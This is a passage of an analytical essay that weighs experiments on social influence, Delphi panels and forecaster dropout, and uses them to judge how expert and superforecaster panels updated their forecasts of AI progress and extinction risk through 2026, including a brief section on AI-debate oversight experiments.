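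Later experiments found more benefit from sharing reasons. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a 1974 experiment by Best in which panels that saw reasons along with statistics were more accurate than panels that saw statistics alone. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, forecasters received only the group's figures, other people's reasons, or no feedback before answering again. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

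If exchanging reasons makes people revise their forecasts less but more accurately, a panel that exchanges arguments and barely moves is not necessarily doing worse than one that exchanges medians and converges. But this experiment provides no evidence in favor of a panel whose forecasts don't improve at all.

Organisers now ask for written reasons far more often than they used to, partly because online tools make them easier to collect and share, according to Belton, Wright and colleagues in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*. One worry is that members of large panels can't take in so much text and will just follow the majority. Belton and colleagues found no evidence of overload in groups of up to 19 among the same 252 people from the 2023 study's experiment. Participants rated the work as moderately demanding whatever the group's size. Those ratings show that people could cope with the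 material, but not that they weighed it well. Participants also read short comments on ten news questions, which is much easier than following a months-long debate about AI.

Estimates can also converge because panellists drop out. Belton and colleagues note that when many people leave a Delphi, those with dissenting views are more likely to go. If the people at 1 and 11 quit the panel of five, the remaining estimates run from 3 to 9, and the panel looks more united although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can avoid mistaking dropout for agreement by comparing only people who answered in both rounds. The 2022 AI risk tournament needed such a check because about half its experts dropped out.

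### Which panels does the charge of conformity fit?

The charge of conformity is best supported for panels that see only a summary of the group's answers. Their members move mostly according to how far they are from the middle, and the spread of answers shrinks much faster than the error. The aggregate still usually improves, so those who defend forecasters for barely changing their minds can't cite these panels as an example of agreement ruining a forecast. They have better grounds for distrusting the narrower spread.

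The evidence doesn't establish that panels that exchange reasons converge mostly by conforming. Their members seem to change their minds less often, and the few experiments have conflicting results on whether the changes help. No Delphi study has tested either kind of panel on forecasts that resolve many decades later, where members can't learn from experience whose judgment to trust.

The AI risk panels belong with those that exchange reasons. The 2023 participants also talked on video calls, which is the kind of contact that Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid. Both panels had plenty of opportunity to conform, but they hardly did. According to the theory of errors, this left the aggregate forecast less accurate than it could have been if the people with worse forecasts would have moved furthest. Dalkey could identify those people among his students by checking their answers against known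 facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa, but forecasts of AI risk can't yet be checked this way.

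## Does seeing other people's estimates make a group more or less accurate?

In a Delphi panel, feedback, written reasons, second thoughts and dropout all affect the final answer. Other researchers have run experiments that control exactly what people see of one another's answers. Some are now standard evidence that social influence worsens a group's judgment, and others that it improves it. The experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measured different things.

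### Five rounds in Zurich

The best-known evidence against letting people see each other's answers comes from Lorenz and colleagues, who asked 144 students to guess facts about Switzerland. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times without talking. On two of the six questions, they saw none of the other members' answers between rounds. On two others they saw the group's average, and on the last two they saw every member's answers from all earlier rounds. They earned money only for answers close to the truth, so nobody gained by agreeing with the group.

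When students saw other people's answers, the spread within groups shrank sharply, but the error of the group's combined answer didn't fall significantly. These students also became more confident than those who saw no one else's answers. When a group's 12 answers were sorted by size, the correct answer moved about one place closer to the edge of the list, so the range of answers became a less reliable guide to the correct one.

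In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the groups' combined answers improved slightly, mostly when students saw the average. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote, although they concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. The improvement was partly luck. Because of a few enormous guesses, the average that students saw was usually above the truth, while most of their own guesses were below it, so students who moved toward the average also moved toward the truth. On a question where most people start too high, the same kind of feedback could have led them further away.

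The individual students' estimates did become more accurate on average. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if the spread of a group's estimates shrinks and its combined error doesn't grow, its members' average error must fall. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) notes that Farrell confirmed this with the Zurich data in 2011. Becker also argues from simulations that the experiment was too small to detect a real improvement in the groups' answers.

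### Letting people talk

Burcu Gürçay, Barbara Mellers and Jonathan Baron were surprised by the Zurich result and ran a similar experiment, which they describe in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as how tall the world's tallest building is. Some answered twice on their own. The others saw the first answers and confidence levels of everyone in their group of 8 to 10. They then exchanged typed messages for 90 seconds and answered again separately.

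Students who discussed their estimates improved on 75% of the questions, while those who worked alone didn't significantly improve on any. When estimating the height of the tallest building, the typical error fell from about 2,090 feet to 950 in one set of discussion groups, but only from 1,770 to 1,670 among students working alone. Paying students for their group's accuracy instead of their own made no consistent difference.

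Gürçay and colleagues then reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measure of accuracy and found that social influence had helped there too. The Zurich measure also led them to much the same conclusions about both datasets. The two studies' different conclusions seem to come more from how the researchers analysed the answers than from how people behaved.

The 75% figure is for individuals. Becker and colleagues later calculated how often a group's mean became more accurate, counting each question a group answered as one case. The mean improved in 72% of cases in the Zurich experiment, which is known for showing that social influence does harm, but in only 55% of cases in the Pennsylvania experiment, which is known for showing that it helps.

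Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found a much larger benefit. They asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute each to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers.

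People's own answers also had 31% less error after the discussion. Answering a second time doesn't explain the crowd's gain, because the averages of second answers improved by less than 3% on the four questions that people hadn't discussed.

Discussion made estimates within each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, so the mistakes of different groups could offset each other. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than that of ten people's first answers. The large gain appeared only with three or more groups. A panel that holds one big debate can't expect the same gain, because it has no other groups' answers to offset its mistakes.

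### Who has influence

When people talk freely, some of them sway the group more than others. Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested how much this matters by placing people recruited online in 26 networks of 40. Everyone estimated things in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Twice, they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In half the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In the other half, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else.

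In the equal networks, the spread fell by 43%, individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's mean by 10%. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Their individual error fell by only 3%, and their groups' means didn't significantly improve.

The networks with a hub converged just as much, but on average they became no more accurate. Their estimates moved toward the hub's first answer. When this brought the group's mean closer to the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it moved the mean further away, the error rose by 19%.

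The mean improved in the equal networks because people who started out more accurate revised less, as Dalkey's theory of errors would predict. If everyone had given the same weight to their neighbours' answers, the mean would have stayed roughly where it was.

Inaccurate people might revise more simply because they tend to be further from everyone else, and so have further to move. Becker allowed for this by comparing people who were equally far from their neighbours' average. The correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was still 0.25, down from 0.41. Groups in which this correlation was stronger also improved more. In the Pennsylvania experiment, too, the most accurate member of each group moved less than the others on 75% of questions, and the least accurate member moved more on all of them.

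These results partly support people who defend holdouts. Accurate people helped their groups by keeping their estimates while less accurate people moved toward them. If everyone had kept their original estimates, the mean would not have improved.

### When individuals gain and the consensus loses

In all these experiments, people recorded their own answer before they saw anyone else's, but forecasters outside the laboratory often see other people's estimates first. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, and tracked how much public information users viewed before making a forecast. The more they viewed, the less weight they gave to their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate.

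People who look at others' estimates may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize that restricted what users could see for randomly selected stocks and users. They report that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. The results persuaded Estimize to become a "blind" platform in November 2015.

Seeing a published estimate can make the group's average forecast less accurate even if every forecaster uses the estimate perfectly. Suppose the published estimate has an expected squared error of 1, each of 25 forecasters has private information with an expected squared error of 4, and all the errors are independent. If the forecasters ignored the published estimate, their average would have an expected squared error of 4/25, or 0.16. But each forecaster minimizes their own expected squared error by giving the published estimate 80% of the weight,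 which reduces it from 4 to 0.8. If all 25 do this, their forecasts share the published estimate's error, and the expected squared error of their average is 0.65, about four times as high as if they had ignored it.

The group becomes less accurate because the private forecasts are lost. If the website had recorded them first, anyone could still have averaged them to get the better answer, whatever the forecasters did afterwards.

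### Forecasting in teams

The experiment closest to how superforecasters work was run by the Good Judgment Project, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The group competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) compared forecasters randomly assigned to work alone or in teams. Team members shared information and discussed the reasons for their forecasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years.

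Teams were about 10% more accurate than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. But averaging the forecasts of people who never talk also usually beats a typical person working alone. Someone running a panel would therefore want to know whether a team's average forecast is more accurate than the average forecast of the same number of people working separately.

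The benefit may not have come mainly from team members changing each other's minds about the evidence. Gürçay and colleagues, who all also worked on the tournament study, say that team members motivated one another and corrected obvious errors in each other's forecasts. Correcting an error improves a forecast without settling any real disagreement.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the tournament's data with a statistical model that estimates forecasters' underlying ability from the choices they made. Its results differed from the original interpretation once it controlled for aspects of the method that the first analysis had not. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence for teams than people who cite the 10% figure tend to assume.

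### Why the results differ

The table sets out the experiments on numerical estimates by what people saw and by whose accuracy changed.

| Experiment | What people saw | Recorded their own answer first? | Individuals | Group's combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers | Yes | Improved | Little change |
| Gürçay and colleagues | Numbers and typed discussion | Yes | Improved on 75% of questions | Mean improved in 55% of cases |
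| Becker, equal networks | Neighbours' average | Yes | 23% less error | Mean had 10% less error |
| Becker, networks with a hub | Neighbours' average | Yes | Not compared here | Followed the hub |
| Navajas and colleagues | Face-to-face discussion | Yes | 31% less error | Improved |
| Da and Huang | Public information | No | Improved | Got worse |

Individuals became more accurate wherever the table reports individual results. Results for the combined answer conflict, with the clearest drop in accuracy on Estimize, where people saw other information before committing to a forecast. Becker and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the wider literature. They advise managers who need a numerical estimate to have people answer independently, then discuss the question with everyone able to take part equally, and then use the group's revised answer.

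The other differences may depend on whether people shared reasons or only numbers, and there is some evidence for this. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce their groups' answers with seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done, at 7.7 out of 10.

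But estimates in Becker's equal networks became more accurate even though people saw only numbers, so groups can improve without sharing reasons. Becker also points out that Navajas and colleagues had no comparison groups that exchanged written information instead of talking. Their experiment shows that a minute of conversation helped, but not how much of that benefit people could have got from just seeing four other people's estimates.

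The effect of seeing other people's estimates also depends on how the first answers are spread. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people had first guessed far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, but when the first answers were more evenly spread around the middle, groups did better with equal influence.

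Giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person can improve a group's answer more often than it worsens it. Suppose the true answer is 100, nine people guess 80 and one guesses 2,000, so their mean is 272. If one person's guess, chosen at random, gets a third of the weight and the group's mean gets the rest, there is a 90% chance that the person guessed 80, which improves the group's answer to 208, and a 10% chance that they guessed 2,000, which worsens it to 848.

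The group's estimate is usually closer to the truth when one member has extra influence. But its average error is 172 either way, and the extra influence more than doubles its average squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues define success in their model as how often a group gets closer to the truth, and they note that other measures can give different results. For a panel advising on catastrophes, a small chance of a very bad forecast may matter more than being slightly closer most of the time.

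*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why studies of ordinary discussion contradict each other. Talkative or persuasive people can become hubs in a committee meeting without being assigned the role. Whether the discussion helps then depends on the answers people had before it began. This could explain why the typed discussions in Pennsylvania reliably made individuals more accurate but improved the groups' means only a little, although the experiment didn't measure who had influence.

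### Groups that have to vote

Discussion is riskier when a group has to choose between two options. Becker and colleagues asked groups of 20 people questions such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. People voted, saw how the others had voted, and voted again. On average, the share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points when the initial majority was right and fell by 6.3 points when it was wrong. In one group, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%.

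People who were wrong at first switched more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), much as in the experiments with numbers. But this tendency wasn't enough to help groups with a wrong majority. People rarely change their vote when most of the group agrees with them, so most of the switching happens in the minority, and the majority grows whether or not it is right.

Exchanging estimates can make a group's average more accurate but its vote less accurate. In one of Becker's networks, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After they saw each other's answers, their mean rose from 435 to 466, a small improvement. But if they had been asked whether the meal contained fewer than 600 calories, the share wrongly answering yes would have risen from 74% to 84%. Becker and colleagues advise groups that must vote to do so independently or, if members have to talk first,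 to share facts but not opinions about the answer.

### Debates between AI models

Some AI safety researchers hope that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10 scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, argued for opposing statements, one true and one false. The judges, who were people or less capable AI models, read shared arguments but voted separately. They said which statement they believed before and after reading the debate.

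People who judged alone were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. When a single AI model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve. The researchers also tried panels of three to seven judges, who either deliberated or voted separately. For people, a weighted vote gave the best result, and accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

AI judges benefited much less. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Neither voting nor deliberation significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, and adding judges didn't help.

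Deliberating panels of similar judges showed what looks like conformity. A judge in the minority who started with the right answer gave it up more often than one who started with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who had been right were more confident. In panels of dissimilar judges, the pattern reversed.

The result for people fits the advice to share arguments and keep votes separate. The evidence is modest, because the 507 human judgments covered only five experiments and the panels' starting accuracy varied. The AI judges were older or smaller models, and stronger ones may do better. All the judges answered questions with known answers rather than making forecasts.

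### How well do these experiments match an AI risk panel?

Participants in the 2022 tournament first recorded their forecasts alone. In this respect, the AI risk panels resemble the experiments in which seeing other people's estimates did little harm. The Estimize result is a good reason to have forecasters record their forecasts alone first.

It is harder to say who had influence. The one-on-one calls in the 2023 project gave people fairly equal contact with the other camp, somewhat like Becker's equal networks. The comment threads in the 2022 tournament gave more space to whoever posted most. The 2023 forecasts were also very lopsided, with a mean far above the median. In Almaatouq and colleagues' model, a very wide spread like this favours uneven influence. A tendency to guess too high does the same, while a tendency to guess too low can favour equal influence, and nobody knows which way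 the AI forecasts err.

The panels also differ from every experiment here in how people came to disagree. The AI risk participants belonged to two camps that had studied the subject for months or years, while the students in Zurich and Pennsylvania had no side to defend and had probably never thought about most of the questions. The Good Judgment Project is more like the panels because its teams discussed real forecasts over a long period, but its questions resolved soon enough for researchers to score them within the two years.

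None of the experiments tested forecasts of rare and distant events. The benefit that Becker found depends on inaccurate people being more willing to revise their estimates, and people may have little sense of how accurate they are about something that nobody has ever been scored on. An experiment on rare events would also need many questions. Even with 100 independent events that each had a 3% chance of happening, which was the median expert's 2022 estimate for extinction from AI, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened.

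## Did the AI risk panels have independent errors worth keeping?

Nobody can yet score the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction, but 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. Those questions covered AI benchmarks, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The results give some idea of whether participants made different mistakes, which can cancel out when their forecasts are combined, or the same ones.

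### How accurate were the two groups?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores would have put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median beat about 84% of participants. It would have been no more accurate than the individual forecasts if they had all contained the same mistake, so participants' errors must have differed to some extent. This result supports the defense of belief stasis more than any other in the tournament.

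But it compares the median with the individuals who produced it, not a divided panel with one that converged. If all the participants had adopted the panel's median at the end, the median would have been exactly as accurate as before, and the typical participant's accuracy would have improved by the full standard deviation. Participants who cared about their own accuracy would therefore typically have done better to adopt the median on these questions.

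A direct test of the safeguard view would compare the accuracy of the median first-round forecast with that of the median final forecast. This test would show little if participants changed their short-range forecasts as rarely as their forecasts for 2100, because the two medians would be almost the same.

The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The panel's median may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, combining the forecasts of a large, well-paid panel cancelled much of the individual error but left about as much error as extending the trend.

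### Missing in the same direction

AI did better than participants expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Superforecasters had given these results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across all four results, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

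These numbers look like a shared error, but one such result can't establish that, because all forecasts of a single event miss in the same direction. Even for a good forecaster, about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance should happen.

If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They weren't independent, though, because faster AI progress makes all of them more likely. If a single surge in progress decided all four, the chance of all four happening would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters were badly surprised on either assumption. The experts were too, but their forecasts may have implied a chance as high as about 1 in 12.

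EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of a larger sample, about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

Numerical questions test shared error better, because forecasts can be too high or too low. The table lists three such questions and the share of the two groups' average squared error that averaging their medians removes.

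| Question | Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Error removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50/kg | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | 2% |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 9% |
| First AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | 2035 | 2030 | 10% |

If the two groups' errors had been independent and equally large, taking the midpoint of their forecasts would have removed about half the error on average. Here it removed almost none, because both medians were on the same side of the result each time. But the institute picked these questions because their results were surprising, so they aren't a fair sample of the 38. Some individuals may also have been on the other side of the result, which the group medians don't show.

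Shared misses don't show that participants copied one another, because some events surprise everyone. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared, unforeseeable surprise and an independent mistake of their own, and the two are equally large on average. Any two forecasters' errors will then have a correlation of 0.5, even if they have never met. Keeping forecasters apart helps keep their own mistakes independent, but it can't remove the correlation caused by the shared surprise.

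Holding firm rather than meeting in the middle made little difference to the panel's accuracy on these three questions. Any hydrogen forecast between $3.50 and $4.50 is much too low, and any Olympiad date between 2030 and 2035 is much too late. The experts expected faster progress in both fields than the superforecasters did. They were therefore closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology, so deferring to them would have made two of the three forecasts worse.

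### What the members of each group had in common

About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had therefore probably read the same books and blog posts and heard the same arguments from the same people, so their first-round forecasts, though independent of the tournament's discussions, were not independent of earlier ones.

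Superforecasters share a different background. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a yearly geopolitical forecasting tournament, where questions resolve soon, usually before much has changed. People who habitually expect slow change do well under those conditions, as the no-change rule did on the 38 questions. If that habit helped many of them qualify, they would tend to be wrong together when something changes fast.

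Adding a second group of forecasters with different habits can help a panel more than adding many members to the first. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. One group, however large, is then worth at most two independent forecasters. Adding a second group of the same size raises that limit to four if the groups' errors are unrelated, but only to 2.5 if they have a correlation of 0.3. The tournament's organisers were right to recruit both kinds of forecaster, but the benefit depends on how often both groups err together, as both did when forecasting AI progress.

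Accuracy on the resolved questions does not indicate which camp to trust about 2100. The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Unlike Dalkey with his students, an organiser therefore has no good way to identify the people whose forecasts should have moved.

A score that mixes hydrogen prices with AI benchmarks may be a poor measure of who understands AI. On the four AI results alone, the experts did better, and they were also the group with the higher estimates of AI risk. These results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between about 4, if one surge in progress explains all four, and 65, if the results were independent. That gives superforecasters good reason to expect faster progress than they did, but much weaker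 reason to raise their forecasts of extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the AI they build. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Did a newer panel do better?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly surveys of a separate panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three, which included 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Panel members answer separately, without debating one another. They give written reasons and earn more if their forecasts are accurate.

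Individual experts disagreed a great deal. Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between forecasters and half from each forecaster's own uncertainty. But as groups, computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists gave similar answers, and superforecasters mostly agreed with them, though they expected slightly less progress. The panel therefore didn't have the kind of divide between camps that the 2022 tournament had.

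Despite that spread, most of the experts underestimated AI progress in mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days each, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. At least three quarters of the experts therefore forecast a lower score for 2030 than AI had already reached in 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

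Todd, a member of the panel, found the same pattern elsewhere. He forecast that AI would score 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but it had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The panel wasn't too cautious about everything. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

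People outside the panel made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only a little. An average that gave some weight to the AI Futures Project or the company leaders would therefore probably have been more accurate about the pace of AI progress than the panel alone, but many panel members thought these people extreme. These forecasters sometimes underestimated too. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company is earning $38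 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion.

### Moving without a debate

The newer panel also shows how forecasters change their minds when they aren't arguing with an opposing camp. In the summer of 2025, its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Members answered again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level for those who answered both times.

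| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In the newer panel, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell by slightly more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two camps closed 8% of their gap in log-odds after eight weeks of argument. The comparison is loose because the newer panel considered AI's importance while the 2023 camps considered catastrophe, and the newer panel's groups started close together.

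The experts raised their forecasts the second time they answered, even though both other groups had given lower figures the first time, so they were not simply copying the rest of the panel. They could have looked up those figures by the spring of 2026, since Murphy and colleagues say that panel members can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute has reported the results. The obvious explanation for the rise is nine months of rapid AI progress, though people who talk to AI researchers all day may also pick up their colleagues' views.

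The superforecasters' larger rise is harder to interpret. They had expected less of AI, so the same news should have surprised them more and justified a bigger change. They may also have given some weight to the experts' published answers. The figures would fit learning from the news alone just as well as a mixture in which the news raised both groups by about 0.3 and each then moved about a quarter of the way toward the other. A quarter is close to the weight people usually give to advice in experiments.

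Individuals changed their answers more than the averages show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. About a quarter of the panel therefore changed its view of AI by about the difference between credit cards and electricity, but most of these changes cancelled out. Some of them may reflect carelessness in answering a vague question twice, but forecasters who were herding would have moved in the same direction.

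By then the superforecasters had also come to expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. For artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, their median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both groups still seem to have underestimated near-term progress. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, a new measurement put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

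### Did forecasters learn or herd in November 2026?

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters substantially shortened their AI timelines at the same time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, focuses on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all six forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) describes a similar change at Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes,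 which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

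A surprise of that size can justify a large change in forecast by someone who ignores everyone else's opinion. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027. They think a speed-up this large had a 30% chance of appearing by now if that forecast is going to come true, and a 3% chance if not. Learning of the speed-up multiplies their odds by 10, which raises their probability from 30% to 81%.

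The group's earlier updates also look more like responses to evidence than steady movement in one direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Others in the same circle have reported disappointments. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but well short of the very fast case he had thought plausible.

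None of this makes the November forecasts independent of one another, since the six forecasters work and publish together. Sentinel recruited its forecasting team from Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters to which Lifland has also belonged. These people follow one another's numbers closely. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter described his medians by whether they were closer to Lifland's or Kokotajlo's, and decided after more thought that they were close to Lifland's on both milestones he compared.

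More seriously, much of the shift rests on one measurement, and everyone who relied on the report would share any mistake in it, however carefully they read it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. AI's 80% share of that, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times, with a central estimate of about 1.7. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress no more in November than one version of the group's calculation assumes it did in May. If the example above also includes a 10% chance that METR's method would produce such a high figure when the real speed-up is small, the forecaster should go from 30% to about 56% instead of 81%.

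Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simpler calculations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the calculations extrapolate from Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Tests of other companies' models would be a better check. METR has since published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which provides different evidence by using publicly available models, though METR is still the evaluator.

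As far as outsiders can tell, the November shift was therefore mostly learning, since it followed surprising evidence that the forecasters had described and weighed. Counting the AI Futures Project and Sentinel as two independent confirmations would still be a mistake. Both groups may have reasoned well but still added little to what METR had found.

### From faster progress to the risk of extinction

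None of these shifts is a forecast of extinction. In 2023, both camps already thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of hundreds. Someone can expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still think people will keep it under control.

Newer risk forecasts do suggest that the pace of AI progress matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if its capabilities advance rapidly, but only about 30% if they advance slowly. If those were the only two possibilities and the total risk were the same in both, an expert who went from a 25% to a 75% chance of rapid progress should raise AI's share of the risk from about 39% to 58%. These figures measure AI's share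 of the risk rather than its size, and even that share changes only modestly for such a large shift in expectations.

The consequences should be larger for some of the 2023 skeptics, because they had argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. A skeptic who now expects AI to outperform professionals at all office work by the 2040s has lost much of that argument and would need another reason to stay near 0.1%.

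## What pattern of updating should an AI risk panel show?

A skeptic whose risk estimate stays near 0.1% while they expect faster AI progress could be stubborn or could have other reasons for the estimate that still hold. Organisers can't tell which from the estimate alone. To judge a panel, they need to know who changed their forecasts, what those people had just seen, and which of their other forecasts changed at the same time.

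### Nobody can expect to move in a known direction

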